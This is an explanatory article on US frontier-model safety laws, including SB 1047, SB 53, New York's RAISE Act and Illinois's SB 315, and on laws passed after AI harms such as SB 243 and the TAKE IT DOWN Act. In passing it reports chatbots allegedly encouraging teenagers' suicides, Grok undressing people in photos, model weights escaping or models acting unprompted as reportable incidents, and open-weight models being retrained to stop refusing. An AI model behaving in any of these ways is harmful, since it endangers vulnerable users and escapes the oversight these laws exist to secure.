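# Frontier-model safety laws and laws passed after AI harms: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and their successors

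## What is a frontier-model safety law?

A frontier-model safety law, or frontier law, is a statute meant to prevent catastrophes by putting duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a program that only scores loan applications. US state legislatures have passed four such bills: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

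Bills of this kind are rare. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions, including 320 on deepfakes but only a dozen on AI safety, in nine states. Unlike most AI bills, which deal with how people use AI, a frontier law deals with the making of the model itself. Legislators wrote the four bills before any catastrophe of the kind they describe had happened. Deciding whether a smaller event prompted them requires a few definitions.

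### Development and deployment

An airline's website might have a chat assistant that rebooks cancelled flights. The airline probably didn't build the underlying model. An AI company developed it by gathering text, training the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, tuning it on examples of good answers, and testing it for errors and dangerous abilities. The company's own engineers may have used the model to write code long before any customer saw it, and that counts as development too. Deployment came next, when the AI company sold the airline access to the model, the airline wrote instructions about its fares and refunds, and passengers started using the assistant.

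A legislature can regulate how a model is deployed or how it is developed. Rules on deployment would bind the airline, or the AI company as the seller of a product. They might require telling passengers that they are talking to software, or honouring a refund that the assistant promises. Such rules would make sense whatever the model's size. Rules on development would bind the AI company regardless of how the airline used the model. They might require the company to publish how it checks whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or to guard the files that hold the trained model against theft. MultiState describes SB 53 as a shift from regulating businesses that use AI tools on their customers to regulating the companies that build the models.

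The legal meaning of "deploy" is narrower than the everyday one. In the Illinois act, to deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count. A model used only by a company's own employees is therefore not deployed under the act, even if thousands of them use it every day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, had a wider definition that also covered using a frontier model, but legislators removed "use" in a 2026 amendment.

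These laws also cover internal use, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and that a report on released models would miss them. Some duties apply only when a model is released, so "laws on development" is a slight simplification. More exactly, the laws apply to the developer from the training run onward, whatever anyone later builds with the model.

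A reasonable argument for regulating deployment instead is that the same model can be harmless in a flight-booking assistant and dangerous in a hospital. In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for ignoring this difference. The counterargument is that an airline can't find out whether the model it rents could help someone make a weapon, and that a model stolen from its developer can do damage without an airline or any other business deploying it.

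### The compute threshold

Frontier-model safety laws cover the largest AI models, which legislators identify by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The Illinois act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

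Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that it processes in training. The 6 comes from the mechanics. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust every parameter afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens:

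6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

That model is just over the threshold. A model with half the parameters, trained on twice the tokens, would take the same amount of computation. The formula counts only *active* parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so a model with several trillion parameters may use only 1 trillion for any one token.

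The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. The Assembly committee's analysis and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier bills by a Washington think tank, both mistakenly give the unit as operations "per second". The text of SB 1047, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, used both measures. It set the threshold for a model at 10^26 operations, and separately defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real training runs get well under the theoretical maximum, so something like a month is more realistic.

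The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, and CSIS finds that most state bills still use it as their reference point. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to models starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth as much. New York and Illinois also count computation used after the original training run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on that run and another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold.

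CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models over the 10^26 threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number over the threshold is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training and outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS infers from Epoch's list that SB 53's heavier duties apply to two companies in practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies at five to eight, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A count of released models can also miss companies that a law already covers, because under the Illinois definition a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model over the threshold, not when it finishes.

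Although the worry is about what a model can do, the laws measure training computation because a developer can work it out before the run begins, when nobody yet knows the model's abilities. Computation and ability have also tended to go together. The Assembly committee reasoned that progress has come mostly from scaling up training resources, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation.

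The link between computation and danger is loose, though, and the legislators knew it. The same committee expected the computation behind a dangerous model to fall as training became more efficient. Newsom had warned in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. New York's June 2025 text tried to address this by also covering models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one) if the computation cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks R1, the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, probably prompted this clause. The legislature later dropped it. California's legislators only acknowledged, in the findings of ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic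 risk and may need a further law.

### The revenue line

All four bills pair the computation threshold with a dollar threshold. SB 1047 based it on the cost of training the model, which had to exceed $100 million. New York's June 2025 text used a similar measure, more than $100 million in total spending on training frontier models. SB 53 uses the developer's annual revenue instead. Its drafters first set the threshold at $100 million and then raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that the Assembly committee says were made "to address opposition concerns". New York and Illinois have since adopted the $500 million figure.

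The revenue threshold divides companies into two tiers. Any company over the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and it has stricter duties. The committee reasoned that these should fall on companies with more resources. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Senate floor, Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued that it would put no burden on smaller companies.

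But the compute threshold already excludes most small businesses. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that companies above 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which few small businesses do. The revenue threshold adds relief only for the few companies that can raise the money for such a large training run but don't yet sell much. Their models could be just as dangerous as anyone else's. This group should also grow, because the cost of 10^26 operations falls as chips improve, while the threshold stays fixed.

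Revenue has a practical advantage over training cost because accountants already measure it. New York's earlier text left each developer to assess its own costs from average cloud-computing prices. Brookings reports a worry that companies could stop training just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The statutes partly address this by counting affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside a large technology group can't pass as a small company, but they have no similar rule to stop a developer from ending a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

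### Harm-driven and anticipatory law

A law is harm-driven if an identifiable harm that had already happened prompted its drafting or passage. It is anticipatory if legislators drafted it to prevent a harm that had not yet happened. The terms describe a law's origin, so either kind can be strict or weak.

An anticipatory law can still be based on evidence. The Assembly committee's case for SB 53 drew on experiments, including one from 2022 in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity and, within six hours, had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons on a computer. That experiment is evidence about what could happen, but it harmed no one, so a law that rests on it is still anticipatory.

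The committee called this difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts. Legislators who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI abilities may catch society unprepared or leave it too late to act. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he rejected the bill because he thought it was too little informed by evidence about how AI systems were developing. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement that the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

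Sponsors' descriptions of their own bills are weak evidence of where the bills came from, so it helps to ask the same three questions about every law.

- **Event.** Does the text, or its sponsor, name a triggering event?
- **Timing.** Was the text written before that event?
- **Fit.** Do the duties match the harm that occurred?

Suppose an airline's assistant invents a refund policy, passengers lose money, and the legislature then makes airlines honour whatever their assistants promise. That law is harm-driven, because it was written after a specific event and would have protected the passengers who were harmed. Now suppose a senator tells the same passengers' story while introducing a bill that makes AI companies guard their models against theft. This bill also follows the event, but it would not have saved the passengers any money. It had some other origin, and the senator used their story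 to help win support for it.

Checking the timing can also show that an event did not inspire a bill. A bill may sit in committee for a year until a disaster gets it passed, and its sponsor may then talk as though the disaster had inspired it. Such a law is harm-driven under the definition above because the harm drove its passage, but its drafting was anticipatory, so the two facts need separate entries. If nobody names an event, timing and fit can't be checked, and the law counts as anticipatory. This classification is provisional because legislators may have had an event in mind without mentioning it.

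### When the four bills became law

The timing question depends on when somebody wrote the text, and official dates of introduction can be badly misleading about that. The worst case is SB 315, which was introduced in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation was introduced*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that an amendment filed on 11 May 2026 added the AI text, and both houses had passed it by 29 May. Work on the AI legislation had begun by 3 February at the latest, when Edly-Allen filed a separate bill under the AI title, as FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* shows.

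New York has enacted two versions of its law so far. The first was introduced in the Assembly (BillTrack50, *NY A06453*) and passed both houses in June 2025 (Plural Policy, *S 6953*). The governor signed it that December, as its sponsor announced (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). A second bill, signed in March 2026, replaced the whole article (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) and moved the law's start date to January 2027 (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

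The dates for SB 1047 come from Inside Global Tech, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the history of SB 53, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the date it took effect. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the date of the Illinois signing.

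| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Signed or vetoed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 (Assembly); 27 March 2025 (Senate) | 12 June 2025; replacement text 11 March 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; replacement text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
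| Illinois SB 315 | 24 January 2025 (lending bill); AI text filed 11 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |

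## What did the laws passed after AI harms require, and of whom?

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. The bill followed the death of a 14-year-old boy. Two federal measures also came after AI harms. A 2024 ruling covered phone calls with AI-generated voices, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covered intimate images. All three measures put duties on whoever made the call, published the image or offered the chatbot to the public. None of them set rules for how AI companies train models or what they test them for.

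### The robocall ruling

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary and "save your vote". Reuters reported the calls on 22 January. Seventeen days later, the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), released a ruling on AI-generated voices, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

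The FCC could move this fast because it didn't need a new statute. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already prohibits using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in most calls to homes without the recipient's prior consent. The commissioners declared that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking. Anyone who calls with such a voice must therefore get that consent, in writing if the call includes advertising. The message must also identify who is responsible for it. AI-voiced calls remain legal for callers who follow these rules, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although some headlines described the ruling as a ban.

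The FCC's ruling binds callers and places no new duty on companies that make voice-cloning software, even if the software lets anyone copy a president's voice. According to *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein, the FCC can fine violators and potentially block telephone companies that fail to act against illegal AI calls. People who receive the calls can claim money, and state attorneys general can sue. The FCC had already fined the organizers of a 2020 robocall scheme to suppress votes about $5.1 million, which gives some idea of how large the fines can be.

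It is less clear than the dates suggest that the ruling originated in the New Hampshire calls. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, about two months before the calls, and had written then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. Attorneys general from 26 states urged it to confirm this on 16 January 2024, six days before the Reuters story. The ruling mentions the fake Biden only in a footnote, beside an article on scammers who imitate people's relatives, though Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave the calls much more prominence in a separate statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), another law firm's account, attributes the chairwoman's proposal at the end of January to both the calls and the attorneys general.

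The legal reasoning existed before the calls, but the calls probably explain why the FCC finished in February rather than some months later. That makes the ruling harm-driven, though weakly. The inquiry was also partly a response to existing harms, since voice-cloning scams were in the news throughout 2023.

The consent rule is also an imperfect fit for the harm. It covers the calls because the voters hadn't agreed to them. But a recorded message was probably already illegal as a "prerecorded" voice, and someone who impersonates the president to keep people from voting is unlikely to seek their consent. The ruling mostly helps enforcers, who no longer have to argue in court that the rule covers cloned voices.

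### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, 14, of Texas and Francesca Mani, 15, of New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them and other girls. Chow (2025) reports in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that when they asked social media platforms and school boards for help, they were met with silence or indifference. Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz's office, which drafted the bill. Cruz and a dozen other senators unveiled it on 18 June 2024, as Stepman (2024) reported in *Cruz Announces Bill to Crack Down on 'Deepfake' Revenge Porn*. An attempt to attach it to a spending deal failed that December. The Senate passed it in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

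The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two parts that bind different people. One makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are images, made with AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. For images of adults, the publisher must have intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

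The other part binds platforms, meaning public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and sites that regularly publish such images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A platform must give victims a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, it must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the duty began in May 2026, 31 months after the original harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

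This law is much easier to trace to an AI harm than the robocall ruling. The statute names no victim, but its sponsors pointed to the school cases. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the bill, mentions high-profile cases of girls "targeted by their classmates", and Cruz's office wrote the text after those cases. The law's duties also match what the girls lacked. Mani told Chow that Cruz had personally called a Snapchat executive to ask for the removal of her pictures, and the 48-hour rule gives victims the same help without a senator's intervention.

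Critics object that a platform facing a 48-hour deadline will also remove lawful material. Twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate of this in February 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thinks technology companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from civil liability for what users post.

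Neither part covers the companies whose software made the pictures, at least not as makers. In an early enforcement step, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The agency complained that the companies seemed to have no process for victims to request removal of images on their sites. The removal duty would presumably not apply to a nudify company that never hosted the results, however many pictures its tool produced. By September 2026 the agency was asking the public to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

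### California's SB 243

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she alleges that the company used addictive design features to draw her son in, and that the bot urged him to "come home" seconds before he died. Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings, and Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

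California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "operators", defined as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, such as an airline's rebooking assistant. Because the law has no threshold for computation or revenue, it covers a ten-person start-up that offers a companion chatbot built on a rented model. It doesn't cover a company that trains an enormous model but runs no companion service. Padilla's office said the law lets families sue "negligent developers", but the statute uses the term "operator".

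An operator has to do the following:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled about it
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to software
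- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for those minors
- warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made

A person injured by a violation of the act can sue for a court order requiring compliance and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The act sets no fine for a state agency to collect.

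Setzer's death passes the test on event and timing because Padilla's office cites it and it came before the bill. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the final Senate analysis, lists the bill's author as its source, whereas an advocacy group co-sponsored SB 53. In August 2025, Padilla also wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. The bill was already seven months old when Padilla wrote, so Raine's death could have helped it pass but did not inspire it.

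SB 243's crisis referral requirement addresses Garcia's complaint that the bot offered her son no help, but the law does less about her complaint of addictive design. The July 2025 version of the bill, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. The enacted text omits that duty, which would have come closest to regulating how companies build these systems. An operator can probably meet most of the remaining requirements without changing the underlying model, for example by adding a filter that scans messages for suicidal language and displays a hotline number.

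(SB 243 was not quite the first law of its kind, despite the title of Padilla's press release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York had put similar rules on companion chatbots earlier in 2025.)

When Newsom signed SB 243, his office listed it with SB 53 and fourteen other bills on children and online safety. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Governor of California, 2025) quotes him on "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech". Those examples are good evidence of what led to SB 243, but very little evidence of what led to SB 53, because SB 53's duties concern mass casualties. One company can easily fall under both laws. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and ChatGPT arguably meets the definition of a companion chatbot, which depends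 on what a system can do, not how its maker advertises it. California would then require OpenAI to have a safety framework for the models it trains and a suicide protocol for the service it runs.

### Origin and target

The laws differ in whether they anticipate harms or respond to them, and in whether they regulate development or deployment. These distinctions are separate, so sorting the laws by both gives four combinations.

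| | Aimed at development | Aimed at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipatory** | SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315; EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Colorado's 2024 AI Act (repealed before it took effect) |
| **Harm-driven** | None before mid-2026 | Robocall ruling, TAKE IT DOWN Act, SB 243 |

Colorado's act shows that legislators can also anticipate harm from deployment. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. In his letter to the legislature, which Data Privacy and Security Insider (2024) quotes, he described a duty on developers and deployers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when AI systems make consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or education. The act bound developers only for systems meant for such decisions. A small vendor of hiring software could have had many duties under it, but training a huge general-purpose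 model did not create any by itself.

The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the act to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers, which the Future of Privacy Forum had organized, not to any particular case. The act therefore counts as anticipatory under the test, but this is the most debatable entry in the grid. People had complained about biased software for years before 2024, though no single event comparable to the fake Biden calls or Setzer's death prompted the legislators to act.

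The 2024 act never took effect. Colorado had postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describe as a lighter regime that drops certain obligations of developers and deployers. The old act required companies to act against discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late October 2026 business groups were still pressing the state's attorney general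 to revise the proposed rules and complaining that they had too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are hard to classify for a different reason, because a product release prompted them rather than a harm. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. CSIS recounts that the EU then "scrambled" in 2023 to change the text to address generative AI, and it enacted the law in June 2024. ChatGPT's popularity had shown legislators a gap in the draft without anyone having to be hurt, so the rules count as anticipatory even though they were a reaction.

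The EU rules apply directly to developers, much as the US frontier laws do. Under the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. The EU can also designate a model below its computation threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough. Its rules cover more kinds of harm than the US laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

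That leaves the combination of harm-driven and aimed at development, which was empty before mid-2026. A law of this kind isn't hard to imagine. After the New Hampshire calls, Congress could have required companies that train voice models to test whether the models will imitate a public figure without permission. After Setzer's death, California could have required developers to check, before release, how a model responds over weeks of conversation with a suicidal teenager. Neither did. (With so many AI bills in the states each year, an obscure exception may well exist.)

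Of the laws passed after AI harms, a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology probably comes closest to a frontier-safety law. It applies to the tool that makes the picture, rather than to the published picture as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, and it reaches at least one frontier developer. xAI, whose chatbot Grok had become notorious for undressing people in photographs, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Even if the law survives in court, it covers only one function of a tool. xAI could comply by disabling that function in Grok, and would have no new duty to assess the model while training it or to protect it from theft.

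## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have made AI companies take precautions before training their largest models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final text cites no accident or attack. In its findings, the legislators wrote only that future AI development might help people create weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons.

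### Which models the bill covered

A "covered model" under the bill had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, valued at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data collection did not count towards the cost.

The dollar threshold would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations then needs

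10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The run costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would have covered the model, but at $1 the run costs about $69 million and an identical model would have been exempt. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

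The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on more data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Few businesses that adapt a model for their own customers spend close to that much.

### Critical harm

Most of the duties referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

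- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
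- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

An AI agent that stole $600 million from bank accounts with little supervision would probably fit the third description. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. It also excluded harm done by other software to which the model had made no material contribution.

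### Duties before training and before release

Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company depended on the model.

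Under the bill, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out the tests for critical harm, how those tests dealt with possible later changes to the model, and the conditions for a full shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it, and a senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

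After training, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model.

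SB 1047 would have restricted releases based on the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous ability alone would not have blocked a release. A model that could explain how to culture a pathogen might still have been lawful to sell if the developer had trained it to refuse such requests and had good evidence that the refusals were reliable.

The ban also applied to internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that judged its new model too dangerous to sell could not have used it to write code for its own engineers.

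### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties, and to publish the report with redactions. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, including an estimate of the risk that the company's protocol would not be enough.

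SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Four kinds of event would have counted as incidents if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt: theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

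The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. A worker could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about any AI model that seemed to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. Companies would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who had complained.

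The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

### Penalties based on the cost of training

The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty, and the maximum depended on what the developer had spent on computing power:

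first violation: up to 0.10 × training-compute cost
later violations: up to 0.30 × training-compute cost

For the $139 million model above, the limits would be about $14 million and $42 million. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, they would be $100 million and $300 million. The formula scaled penalties to the size of the project, regardless of the company's profits. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, so the total could be much higher.

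These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm would not have had to reach $500 million. But a company that never wrote a protocol would have owed no civil penalty until that failure caused such harm or posed such a threat. Before then, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance.

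### What the August amendments removed

The bill was stricter until 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed that day's changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The most important were these:

| | Before 15 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
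| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| False statements of compliance | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Fine-tuning for less than $10 million | No permanent exemption | Permanently exempt |
| Details of specific tests | Due before training | Due before release |

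"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in negligence law. A developer meets it by acting as a reasonable person would have, so a careful company could still avoid liability if its model later caused harm that nobody had foreseen.

The change to penalties followed a request from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Anthropic asked legislators in a letter of 23 July to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing the rules before any harm occurred. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the newspaper that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". The penalty change is hard to reconcile with that description, because it took away most of the state's power to punish a careless company before an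 accident.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it by 30 to 9 (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024). The bill lost support in the Senate even though it had become milder. (Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records 48 to 16.) Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly.

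### Open-weight models

Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and change the models. Critics said the bill would require these developers to switch off copies running on other people's computers, which they can't do. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill's "kill switch" would shackle open-source development. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that companies releasing open-source code essentially can't track what others change in it or make sure that an off switch works.

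The final text largely answers this objection, because the full-shutdown requirement covered only models "controlled by" the developer. Bengio (2024), a deep-learning pioneer who supported the bill, wrote that this exception was meant to let open-source developers comply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point in an open reply to Li.

But SB 1047 also required developers to consider, before release, how others might modify a model, and this was a bigger problem for open releases than the shutdown rule. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and other people can train the model to stop refusing. A company could probably still have published a model that was harmless even without its safeguards, but it would have had great trouble justifying the release of one that wasn't.

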